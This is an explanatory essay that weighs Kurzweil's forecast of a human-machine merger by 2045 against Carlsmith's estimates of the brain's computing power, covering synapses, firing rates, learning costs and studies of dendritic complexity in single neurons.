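# Can computers match the human brain, and could people merge with them by mid-century?

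## What is claimed, and what must a reader know to judge it?

By a merger of people and computers, futurists mean a link between brain and machine so close that the two form one thinking system. Its best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author who works on artificial intelligence (AI) at Google. He expects the merger by about 2045 and calls it the Singularity, a term he borrows from mathematics and the physics of black holes as a metaphor for change too large for present-day minds to grasp. The forecast starts from estimates of how much computing a brain does and when machines will do as much. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a survey for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists estimates of the brain's computing going back to one that the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1958. Kurzweil and the roboticist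 Hans Moravec later used such estimates to predict when machines would equal the brain.

### The argument in four steps

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argued at length that computers can match the human brain and that people could merge with them by mid-century. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) updated the argument but kept the main dates.

1. Computers reach the brain's computing power, which Kurzweil put in 2005 at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second.
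2. Software reaches human level by 2029.
3. In the 2030s, robots small enough to travel through the brain's capillaries connect the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles language and abstract thought, to computers in the cloud.
4. The machine part of each mind keeps growing, and by 2045 it has expanded human intelligence millions of times over.

Kurzweil bases all of this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. His evidence is strongest for computing. By his count, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the 2024 book as it had in 2005, after inflation. To extend the trend to robots in the brain, he must also assume that medicine and manufacturing will become information technologies and improve at a similar pace.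 He concedes that nobody can predict a specific project, only the overall course of a technology, much as physicists can predict how a gas behaves without tracking any one molecule. A robot that connects neurons to a network seems much closer to a specific project than to the overall course of a technology. The reviewer for Publishers Weekly (2024) complained that Kurzweil gave little detail on the science his medical nanorobots would need.

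Ray Kurzweil has made several different claims about 2029. In his books, he predicts that a machine will pass the Turing test by then. In that test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges converse by text with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. In the Science Friday interview *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he described a computer that can do anything a human can do. In a Guardian interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll 'expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045'*, he meant the ability of the most skilled humans in a given field, and said a few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays, might take some years longer.

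Kurzweil's claim about 2045 changed between his 2005 and 2024 books. In the first, he predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. In the second, he predicted that people would extend their own minds many millions-fold by 2045. Data centers alone could fulfill the first prediction, but the second requires linking brains to computers.

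Each step could succeed even if the others fail. A computer could match the brain's capacity for arithmetic but lack software with human-level ability. Software could reach human level with less computing than the brain uses, because evolution may not have found the most efficient method. And human-level software in a data center would still have no connection to the brain, since a link needs instruments that read and write signals in living tissue. Kurzweil argues that superhuman AI will help engineers build those instruments. That is a reason to think the link is more likely if the software arrives, but someone must still test the devices in living brains. The link could also come first, because a person might connect to an ordinary database long before any machine could pass for human.

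A working link doesn't guarantee the millionfold gain either. Kurzweil told Science Friday that a wireless connection would let answers appear in the mind without the delay of typing a question into a phone. That would save time, but it would make a mind millions of times larger only if the calculations done in the cloud count as the person's own thinking.

### Neurons, synapses and learning

Neurons are cells that specialize in sending and receiving signals. Branches called dendrites receive most of the input and meet at the cell body, or soma. A single long fiber, the axon, carries the neuron's output away from the soma and splits at its far end to reach other cells.

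The signal is electrical for most of the journey. Pumps in the cell's outer membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and chloride ions different inside and outside, which produces a voltage across the membrane. If that voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage jumps for a moment. This pulse, called a spike, runs down the axon to the terminals, where it lets in calcium. The calcium can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters into a very narrow gap between the terminal and the next neuron. The chemicals cross the gap and bind to receptors on that neuron, which open channels and push its voltage slightly up or down. The junction between the two neurons is called a synapse. When enough upward pushes arrive close together, the receiving neuron reaches its own threshold and produces a spike.

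Synapses differ in how strongly they affect the next neuron. Modelers usually summarize the expected effect of a spike in a single number, the synaptic weight, which is positive if the spike pushes the next neuron toward firing and negative if it holds that neuron back. Weights change depending on how active the neurons on both sides of the synapse have been. On the standard account, much of learning and memory consists of these changes. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind present-day AI, use a simplified version of this scheme. They multiply each input by a weight, add up the results, and learn by adjusting the weights.

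The account leaves out a good deal. Neurons also change how readily they fire, grow new synapses and lose old ones, release chemicals that spread through whole regions, and in places pass current directly from cell to cell. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may also take part in processing. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, who disagreed about whether to start with simple models and require evidence for adding detail, or start with the full biology and require evidence for leaving anything out. That choice affects an estimate of the brain's computing power more than most of the measurements do.

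The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, the mathematician Alain Goriely (2024) pointed out that four brains can establish little, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from about 73 to 99 billion. Data from another group, on five elderly women, give an interval of about 61 to 73 billion, and Goriely found no good explanation for the gap. Lent (2025), the neuroscientist whose group studied the women, defended the usual number in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, stressing how hard post-mortem work on human brains is, but also advised caution in using such figures. The disagreement hardly matters for a comparison with computers, since the extremes differ by less than a factor of two.

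The number of synapses is a bigger source of doubt. The average neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 of them, so the whole brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵.

The brain uses about 400 kilocalories a day, or roughly 20 watts, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. That is little compared with a computer but a lot for an organ. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports that the brain makes up 2 percent of body weight but uses 20 percent of the body's energy. Little of that energy goes to computing in the narrow sense. Levy and Calvert (2021) estimated the ratio in the title of their paper, *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*.

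### Measuring computing power

The common unit for comparing brains with computers is the FLOP/s, or floating-point operation per second. A floating-point operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers, each stored as a set of digits and an exponent.

The quantities are so large that they are easier to read in scientific notation. 10¹⁵ means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros, or a million billion. Each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the number by ten, so a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ spans a factor of ten thousand. Estimates of the brain's computing power routinely differ by that much. They also use different units. Kurzweil counts "calculations per second", while other writers count bits or synaptic events, and none of these converts easily into FLOP/s.

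Using FLOP/s to measure the brain assumes only that a computer with enough FLOP/s could do the same jobs, not that neurons do floating-point arithmetic. But a computer also has to store its data and move it to the processors in time, or the processors stand idle. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation in the 2000s, lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the synaptic weights, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith's FLOP/s figures assume adequate memory and communication, so we cannot conclude from them alone that a given machine is good enough.

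### Three meanings of "matching the brain"

In the weakest sense, a computer matches the brain if, given the same inputs, it produces outputs at least as good, by whatever method. Carlsmith uses this sense, and his examples include reading the description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, or reviewing a scientific paper within a week. This definition doesn't require the computer to be conscious or to be the same person as anyone.

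On a stricter reading, the machine must also work like a brain, but it is hard to say how closely. The standard could be a network with roughly the brain's layout, realistic spikes, or a model of every molecule, and the computing power needed depends almost entirely on which is chosen. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who published a roadmap for brain emulation in 2008, estimated that a coarse network model would need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and that modeling the random behavior of single molecules would need 10⁴³. No fact about the brain makes one level of detail right for every purpose.

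Reproducing one person's brain is harder still, because the model has to carry that person's own memories and habits of mind. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original, while an emulation must also produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory, or report that there was none. A diary holds too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. Kurzweil tried something similar to the diary model when he gathered everything his late father had written to build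 a program that could converse in his father's place. He said, in the interview that PC Gamer quotes, that using it was "a little bit like talking to him."

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 requires only that computers perform human tasks. He also hopes that a brain can be scanned from the inside and backed up, which would require reproducing a particular person. In 2005 he estimated that a simulation at that level could take up to a thousand times more computing than task performance. Evidence that machines can do a person's job therefore doesn't indicate that they could preserve that person.

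### What an existing brain can tell an engineer

The brain is the only known object that does everything a brain does, so examining it is a natural way to estimate what matching it requires. Carlsmith explains the limits of this method by imagining that you want to build a brick bridge over a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. A bridge already stands there. If it is brick, you can count its bricks and learn that, say, 100,000 are enough. If it is steel, you can try to work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel. Either way, you learn a number that is enough but not the minimum, because a better design might use far fewer. Asking how many bricks a steel bridge is "equivalent" to also makes little sense until someone explains what the answer is for.

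If an estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s covers everything in the brain that matters to its performance, then that much computing power is enough to match that performance, but a more efficient program might need only a small fraction of it. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, the estimate would be close to the true minimum for those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim.

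### Hardware does not supply the software

A computer powerful enough to run a mind would still need the right software, as Kurzweil and Moravec both acknowledged. In 2005 Kurzweil expected engineers to obtain that software by reverse-engineering the brain from increasingly sharp scans, and he thought effective models of all its regions were likely by the mid-2020s.

The worm *C. elegans* shows how hard that route is. It has about 300 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Computing power is not the obstacle, since a single graphics processor can now simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's. Yet the best models reproduce only some of the worm's behavior, such as its zigzag crawl. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to missing data. A wiring map does not include the strength of each connection or the chemistry around it, and when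 experimenters stimulated the worm's neurons one by one, the signals often took different paths from those expected from the map. More data might not be enough either. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 1970s microprocessor. They could observe and alter any part of it, but still failed to produce a meaningful description of how it processed information.

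Machine learning is another way to get software. Engineers train a network on examples until it performs well, without needing to understand the brain. Training can take far more computing than running the finished network. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned from about five million games against itself. A computer just powerful enough to run a human-level system could therefore be far too weak to train one.

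## How much computation do neurons and synapses perform?

The most direct way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count the signals that pass between its cells and work out how many floating-point operations (FLOPs) a computer would need to reproduce each one. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method. A neuron contains a huge amount of chemistry, but he argues that this chemistry affects how well the brain performs a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model of the cell can leave out the rest of the chemistry if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Such models of all the cells involved in a task would together perform it as well as the brain does.

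Carlsmith adds up three costs. The cost of ordinary signaling covers the effect of each spike at each synapse, and the process that makes a neuron fire or stay silent. The cost of learning covers the changes that experience makes to neurons and their connections. A final category takes in every other way that brain cells influence each other. For spikes at synapses, the sum is short:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

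Multiplying the three low values gives the low end of the range, and multiplying the three high values gives the high end. The number of synapses and the firing rate each widen the range by a factor of ten, and the computation per spike widens it by a factor of a hundred.

### How often neurons fire

A neuron can fire more than 100 times a second in a short burst, and some early estimates used 100 as the average. The brain does not have enough energy to sustain that average. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, calculated how many spikes the human cortex can produce with the energy available to it.

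Cells power their work with ATP, a molecule they make mostly from sugar. Lennie took a detailed estimate of the energy a spike uses in a rat neuron and scaled it up for human neurons, which have longer branches and more synapses. One spike uses about 2.4 billion ATP molecules. Just over half restore the balance of ions in the cells that receive the signal, and a third go to sending the pulse along the axon.

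Brain scans show that the cortex burns enough sugar to make about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute. About half of these power the pumps that keep ions on the right side of the cell membrane. The pumps use most of that half to maintain the cells' resting voltage, whether or not the cells fire, which leaves about 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules a minute for spikes. That is enough for each of the 19 billion cortical neurons to spike an average of 0.16 times per second, or about once every six seconds.

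Lennie then repeated the calculation with values that all understate the energy a spike uses, and the average rose only to 0.94 spikes per second. By his best estimate of energy use, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

These averages are lower than the rates experimenters record in living animals, but electrodes tend to pick up the cells that are firing and miss the quiet ones. Carlsmith cites an estimate that more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. A low average also allows some neurons to fire in bursts. If a strong signal is ten spikes in a fifth of a second, then under Lennie's budget about one cortical neuron in 312 can send such a signal at any moment, provided that the rest stay silent.

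AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) also concludes that cortical neurons probably don't average much more than one spike per second, but it relies on Lennie's analysis, so it isn't independent evidence. The experts Carlsmith interviewed tended to use 1 to 10 spikes per second, but he gave most weight to the energy argument and chose 0.1 to 1. If the true average is 10, the top of his range rises tenfold.

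The energy argument has a gap, because Carlsmith applies Lennie's spike rate to all the brain's neurons, but Lennie studied only the cortex. The cortex uses 44 percent of the brain's energy but holds less than a quarter of its neurons. Most of the other neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, and they seem to have comparatively few synapses each, so the gap may matter less than the number of neurons suggests. Lennie's figures imply about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the cortex, which at 0.16 spikes per second would receive about 5 × 10¹³ spikes each second. That is already within Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain.

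### What one spike costs

The low figure of one FLOP per spike comes from the textbook account of a synapse, in which a spike shifts the receiving neuron's voltage by the synaptic weight. A program can reproduce this with one addition. It needs no multiplication, because a spike either arrives or doesn't, so the program either adds the weight or does nothing. Artificial neural networks do multiply, since their units pass on numbers that resemble firing rates. But a real neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so each spike should still account for fewer than two operations.

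The additions don't have to be very precise. A standard FLOP uses 32 bits for each number. The neuroscientist Christof Koch put the useful resolution of a neuron's voltage at 6 or 7 bits, and Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated that a synapse's strength holds at least 4.7 bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough. AI chips can do many more operations per second at low precision, so the precision required affects any comparison between them and the brain.

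Real synapses are less predictable than the textbook account suggests. A spike sometimes releases no neurotransmitter, and the chance of release at a single site varies from under 10 percent to over 90 percent. Carlsmith doubts that this randomness adds much to the computation required, since a computer can easily draw random numbers from a simple distribution, and many network models do without them. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist who builds detailed models of neurons, told him it was an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more complicated ways.

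A spike's effect also lasts some milliseconds, as channels in the receiving membrane open and then close, so spikes that arrive close together combine differently from spikes that arrive far apart. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 FLOPs per spike for this, as a lower bound. Two of Carlsmith's experts thought that a model could summarize the effect easily or leave it out. Carlsmith set his high figure at 100 FLOPs, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and adds a guessed margin for details he might be missing.

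Sarpeshkar's estimate depends heavily on the firing rate. He assumed 240 trillion synapses, 5 spikes per second and about 50 FLOPs per spike, including some for learning, which gives 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At Lennie's rate of 0.16 spikes per second, the same calculation gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

### Working out when a neuron fires

A model must also determine when each neuron fires. Barak Pearlmutter, another of Carlsmith's experts, thought this would add a negligible amount of computation, but it can add as much as the synapses require, even though the brain has at least a thousand synapses for every neuron. In this estimate, a synapse requires computation only when a spike arrives, which happens at most about once a second, while many programs recalculate every neuron's voltage a thousand times a second or more.

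The cost depends on the model of the neuron:

| Model | FLOPs per step | Length of step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit | 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | about 10,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 1,000,000 | about 10¹⁷ |

AI systems commonly use the threshold unit, which outputs zero unless its combined input is above zero. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic of neuroscience, uses differential equations to describe the flow of different ions through the membrane. Eugene Izhikevich reduced such models to two equations. He reports that his version still reproduces the known firing patterns of cortical neurons, including cells that fire fast at first and then slow down, which the simplest spiking models cannot do. The figures for how much computation the two biological models require come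 from Izhikevich's 2004 paper, and Carlsmith did not check them.

He thinks Hodgkin-Huxley models of every neuron would be more than enough, and that many, perhaps most, computational neuroscientists with a view would agree. Some evidence comes from crabs and lobsters, in which about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that control the stomach muscles. Hodgkin-Huxley models reproduce these rhythms well. Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit and found that very different settings could produce nearly the same rhythm, so a model may not need to get every cell exactly right. Eve Marder, a leading expert on the circuit, pointed out that the real one moves smoothly between modes of operation, which most models fail to do.

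Carlsmith estimates that simulating firing takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same range he gives for synapses. The estimate could be too high if, as Paul Christiano suggested, a program can collect a neuron's inputs over many steps and then compute all its spikes for that period at once. All three models in the table treat the neuron as a single point, so the estimate could also be much too low if dendrites do a lot of their own processing.

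### Learning

The estimate so far treats synaptic weights as fixed. But brains can also learn new tasks, so an estimate of the computation needed for everything a brain can do must include learning.

Many of the brain's physical changes are slow. Yi Zuo and colleagues found that over two weeks adult mice lost and grew only 3 to 5 percent of their dendritic spines, the small bumps on dendrites where many synapses form. Adult humans seem to grow at most hundreds of new neurons a day. Even if modeling each of these events took an enormous number of FLOPs, the total would be tiny next to the FLOPs needed to model the 10¹⁴ spikes that arrive at synapses every second. But some synapses strengthen or weaken within a fraction of a second, and one kind of change depends on the order in which two neurons fire, to within a few milliseconds. Slow changes can also depend on molecules that a model would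 have to update constantly, so even a rare change might take a lot of compute to model.

Existing models of learning give some idea of how much computation it requires. A Hebbian rule, which adjusts each weight according to activity on both sides of the synapse, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train AI systems, works backward through a network to calculate how much each weight contributed to an error. This backward pass takes about as much computation as running the network forward, so learning roughly doubles the total.

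Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a more complex synapse, with several variables that change at different speeds, which may help a network learn new things without overwriting old ones. Carlsmith estimates, with great uncertainty, that this would require 2 to 30 times as much computation as a synapse with a single weight. Some more advanced forms of gradient descent would require far more, but he has never heard anyone argue that the brain uses them.

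Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per spike for learning, which again keeps his estimate within 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Several experts found a figure of this size reasonable. Others expected more, including Konrad Kording, who suggested that the brain may adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses, and it has far more channels. Carlsmith considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in the method.

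One of his supporting arguments is weaker than he suggests, because he seems to count the energy used by spikes twice. He takes Lennie's figures to mean that more than half of the cortex's energy goes to ordinary signaling, leaving less than half for learning and everything else. But Lennie attributes 28 percent to the resting voltage of neurons and 13 percent to spikes, about 41 percent in total.

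### Neuropeptides, glia and electrical synapses

Some of the signals that the standard account leaves out clearly matter for behavior. But Carlsmith doesn't think they would add much to an estimate of the brain's computation that already allows for ordinary signaling and learning, because they tend to be slower, less precisely targeted, less common or less clearly useful than spikes at synapses.

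Neuropeptides are relatively large molecules that neurons release into the fluid between cells, where they drift and affect whole groups of neurons. Together with other chemical signals, they can change how an entire circuit responds. But Gareth Leng and Mike Ludwig estimated that some nerve endings need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of them. Because these signals are infrequent and each reaches many cells, they should take much less computing than separate signals to each cell.

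At least some glia seem to take part in the brain's computing. Yu Mu and colleagues found that in zebrafish, astrocytes, a star-shaped type of glia, detect when the fish's actions aren't working and trigger a change in behavior. Better counts show about one glial cell per neuron, rather than the ten that scientists long believed. If each needed as much computing as a neuron, including glia would at most roughly double the estimate. By one estimate, a glial cell uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron, which suggests a smaller role. But a single human astrocyte may influence about two million synapses, so it could need more computing than a neuron.

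The case for ignoring electrical synapses is the weakest. At these junctions, current passes directly between cells within a fraction of a millisecond, even when neither cell is firing, so a model may have to update them at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, electrical synapses would have to be about a thousand times rarer than chemical ones, or their updates would dominate the total. They are thought to be much rarer, but Carlsmith has no count to show they are rare enough. He relies mainly on his sense that neuroscientists treat them as minor. Stephen Larson, who works on a simulation of the worm *C. elegans*, told him that electrical synapses could produce complicated dynamics that take a lot of computing to simulate.

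Some of the experts' doubts apply to the whole approach. Marder said that fast and slow processes interact in a real nervous system, and that the usual division between them partly reflects the limits of experiments and computers. If so, a model might have to update slow variables as often as fast ones. De Schutter argued that evolution works by adding complexity, and that the brain's complexity exists for good reasons.

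### Spikes or milliseconds

The choice that most affects the estimate for synapses is whether to count computation only when a spike arrives. All the figures for synapses do this, but some brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. With a thousand steps a second, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second. Even at one FLOP per update, the total is at or above the top of Carlsmith's range. A more detailed model using 100 FLOPs per update would need 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOPs a second.

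Which method is right depends on what happens at a synapse between spikes. In the simplest model nothing happens, and a program that updates the synapse anyway only adds zero. Today's AI hardware wastes a lot of work this way, and some newer chips try to avoid it. If some quantity at the synapse only fades between spikes, a program can wait for the next spike and calculate how far it has faded. Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan and colleagues built a large simulation of the cortex that updated neurons at every step but synapses only when spikes arrived, so updating synapses this way is practical, at least for simple ones. But if the molecules at a real synapse keep interacting between spikes in ways that matter, the program may have to simulate them continuously.

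Steps of a millisecond might also be too long. Neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to differences of less than ten microseconds between a sound's arrival at one ear and at the other. If the whole brain needed steps that short, the total would rise by another factor of a hundred, to at least 10¹⁹. The owl may be a special case, though, and its neurons might get their precision by combining many inputs that are each less precise.

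Kurzweil's 2005 estimate depends on how much detail is simulated. He gave each of 10¹¹ neurons 1,000 connections, or 10¹⁴ in all, and assumed that a connection takes five milliseconds to reset. That allows 200 transactions a second at each connection and 2 × 10¹⁶ across the brain, which he rounded to about 10¹⁶. For a simulation detailed enough to reproduce someone's personality, he allowed 1,000 calculations per transaction to cover complex interactions in the dendrites, which gave his upper figure of 10¹⁹ calculations a second.

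However, the reset time only limits how often a connection can be used, and Kurzweil treated that limit as the actual rate. Lennie calculated that even 100 spikes per second would multiply the cortex's energy use by 79. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, Kurzweil's 10¹⁴ connections handle only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ transactions a second, which is 200 to 2,000 times fewer than he calculated. The estimate for a personality then falls from 10¹⁹ to between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷.

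One could still defend his figure of 10¹⁶ as the amount of computation needed to update every connection every five milliseconds, whether or not a spike arrives. But if the lower figure is right, his forecast is more likely to come true, because computers need less computing power to match the brain.

### How far to trust the estimate

This method could greatly overestimate the brain's computation. Carlsmith illustrates this by applying it to a V100, a graphics processor made by Nvidia, as if nobody knew how the chip worked. The V100 has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles per second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives an estimate of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times the true figure of roughly 10¹⁴. Counting synapses might be a similar mistake. Recordings from living brains suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies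 mostly along about ten dimensions, so a model might be able to treat large groups of neurons as a unit.

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his findings, Carlsmith (2020) was more convinced by the arguments that less computing would be enough than by the arguments that the brain needs more. He added that it is generally easier to show that some amount is enough than that it is necessary.

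The matching ranges for synapses, firing and learning don't confirm each other. Carlsmith started from one FLOP per spike, added a margin of ten to a hundred, and then noticed that this would cover a variety of models. He says that his low and high values are neither principled nor fully independent.

Agreement with other writers is not much more reassuring, because most published estimates multiply a number of synapses by a firing rate and would share any error in that approach. They differ mainly in the values used. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, still gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which he attributes to disagreement over which events in the brain count as operations. His central value of 10¹⁶ follows earlier reviews that count events at synapses.

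Carlsmith's overall conclusion also draws on other methods, including one based on the energy limits of computation. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would let a computer with the right software match the brain's performance. He puts the chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 percent. Both probabilities are his own judgments, and they leave substantial room for a requirement between the two figures.

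Carlsmith's confidence depends heavily on the people he talked to. He trained as a philosopher and often deferred to experts where he could not judge the neuroscience himself. He looked for a variety of views but did not rigorously try to find a representative sample. The people he interviewed had to be willing to discuss the question, and other interviewees had recommended some of them. He thinks it plausible that this favored people who believe matching the brain takes less computing. Many of his experts admitted that opinions on the subject, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling and the assumptions they were trained in.

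## Are single neurons more complex than the simple estimates assume?

The neuron models behind the estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s treat each cell as a single point, but real dendrites can combine and change inputs before they reach the cell body, a process called dendritic computation. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the largest source of uncertainty about the computing needed to determine when a neuron fires. One experiment, taken at face value, would raise the estimate for the whole brain to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of his range.

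### How dendrites combine inputs

A point neuron adds up its inputs, so a spike at a given synapse always has the same effect. In a real dendrite, the effect also depends on what is happening nearby.

Much of this complexity comes from the NMDA receptor, one of the two main kinds of receptor for glutamate, the neurotransmitter at most excitatory synapses. The other kind, the AMPA receptor, opens whenever glutamate binds to it, and its current fades within a few milliseconds. An NMDA receptor needs glutamate too, but magnesium ions block its channel until the voltage of the surrounding membrane rises. It passes little current if its synapse is active alone, and much more if neighboring synapses have just been active. That current raises the voltage further, which unblocks more NMDA receptors on the same branch. If enough synapses take part, the branch's voltage jumps. Neuroscientists call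 this jump an NMDA spike. The current through NMDA receptors lasts tens of milliseconds, so inputs can combine even if they don't arrive together.

A neuron's response can also depend on the order of its inputs. Tiago Branco and colleagues studied nine synapses on a branch of a mouse neuron. Activating the synapses one after another from the tip toward the soma produced a different peak voltage at the soma than activating them in the reverse order. A point neuron with nine equal weights would respond identically to both orders.

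Dendrites are clearly active in living animals. Carlsmith cites measurements in which dendrites produced 5 to 10 times as many spikes as cell bodies. It is less clear how much this activity contributes to what a brain can do, because many of the experiments use slices of tissue and some effects appear only with particular patterns of input. The effects may also follow fairly simple rules. Yoon (2024), in *Geometrical determinant of nonlinear synaptic integration in human cortical pyramidal neurons*, found that the threshold at which inputs start to combine nonlinearly varies linearly with the synapse's distance from the main trunk of the dendrites.

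### Imitating one rat neuron

One way to measure a neuron's complexity is to see how large an artificial neural network must be to imitate it. Beniaguev, Segev and London tried this with a pyramidal cell, the most common type of neuron in the cortex, in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020; final version in *Neuron*, 2021).

They used a detailed simulation of a large cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. The simulation divides the cell's dendrites into many small compartments, each with its own ion channels. They sent random spikes to the simulated cell's synapses and recorded its output. Then they trained networks to predict from the same spikes, for every millisecond, whether the cell would fire and what its voltage would be. They used a score called the AUC to measure how well the networks distinguished the milliseconds when the cell fired from those when it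 didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A network with a single hidden unit could imitate a simple point neuron, scoring 0.997. For the pyramidal cell, only a network of seven layers with 128 channels each gave a good fit, scoring 0.9911. When the NMDA conductances were removed from the simulated cell, leaving only AMPA receptors, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units scored 0.9913. Most of the difficulty therefore came from the NMDA receptors, but not all of it, since the single-unit network still failed to imitate the cell without them.

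Artificial neural networks needed five to eight layers to reproduce the behavior of one biological neuron, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* In most of the networks, that meant about 1,000 artificial neurons. David Beniaguev, one of the researchers, had expected three or four layers to be enough. His co-author Michael London cautioned that the result doesn't make the cell 1,000 times as complex as an artificial neuron.

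Carlsmith estimated the FLOP/s needed to run the seven-layer network. The first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps in each of 128 channels, which takes about 5.7 million multiplications and as many additions. The other six layers together take about 3.4 million of each. He rounded the total up to 10 million multiplication-addition pairs per millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

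The last step assumes that every neuron in the brain is as complicated as a large pyramidal cell. But most neurons are outside the cortex and seem to have far fewer synapses. Counting only the 19 billion neurons in the cortex would give about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is still 4,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

### Human neurons and rat neurons

Human neurons may be harder to imitate than rat neurons. The same group made the news in July 2026 with a paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences that introduces a measure called the Functional Complexity Index. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, a preprint from 2025, describe how it works. Instead of enlarging a network until it fits a cell, they fixed the network at three layers of 128 units and measured how well it fitted 24 different cells, 12 from rats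 and 12 from humans. They adjusted the inputs so that every cell fired about once per second. The index is

FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

It is 0 when the AUC is 0.999 and 1 when the AUC is 0.9, so a higher index means a worse fit.

The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22, which correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997. The ranges didn't overlap. In the results the group released on Hugging Face as *FCI neuron TCNs*, the simplest human cell scores 0.31 and the most complex rat cell 0.25.

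The total surface area of the dendrites was the best single predictor, accounting for 74 percent of the variation in the index. Adding the length of the longest branch between two forks raised this to 81 percent. The number of such branches was a much weaker predictor.

Synapses accounted for part of the gap in complexity between the species, which shrank but did not disappear when the researchers gave every cell rat synapses. Human synapses pass more current than rat synapses, and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage. Each property alone made the cells only slightly more complex, but together they had a large effect. On one branch of a human cell, activating more than about 35 human synapses at once produced a disproportionately large response, while the effects of rat synapses in the same place added up linearly. The values for the human receptors come from earlier experiments,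 and at least one other study disagrees with them.

These results have important limits because all 24 cells are simulations with random inputs, and their dendrites lack the voltage-dependent sodium and calcium channels found in real dendrites. The index also depends on the network chosen, although the ranking of the cells stayed much the same with other networks.

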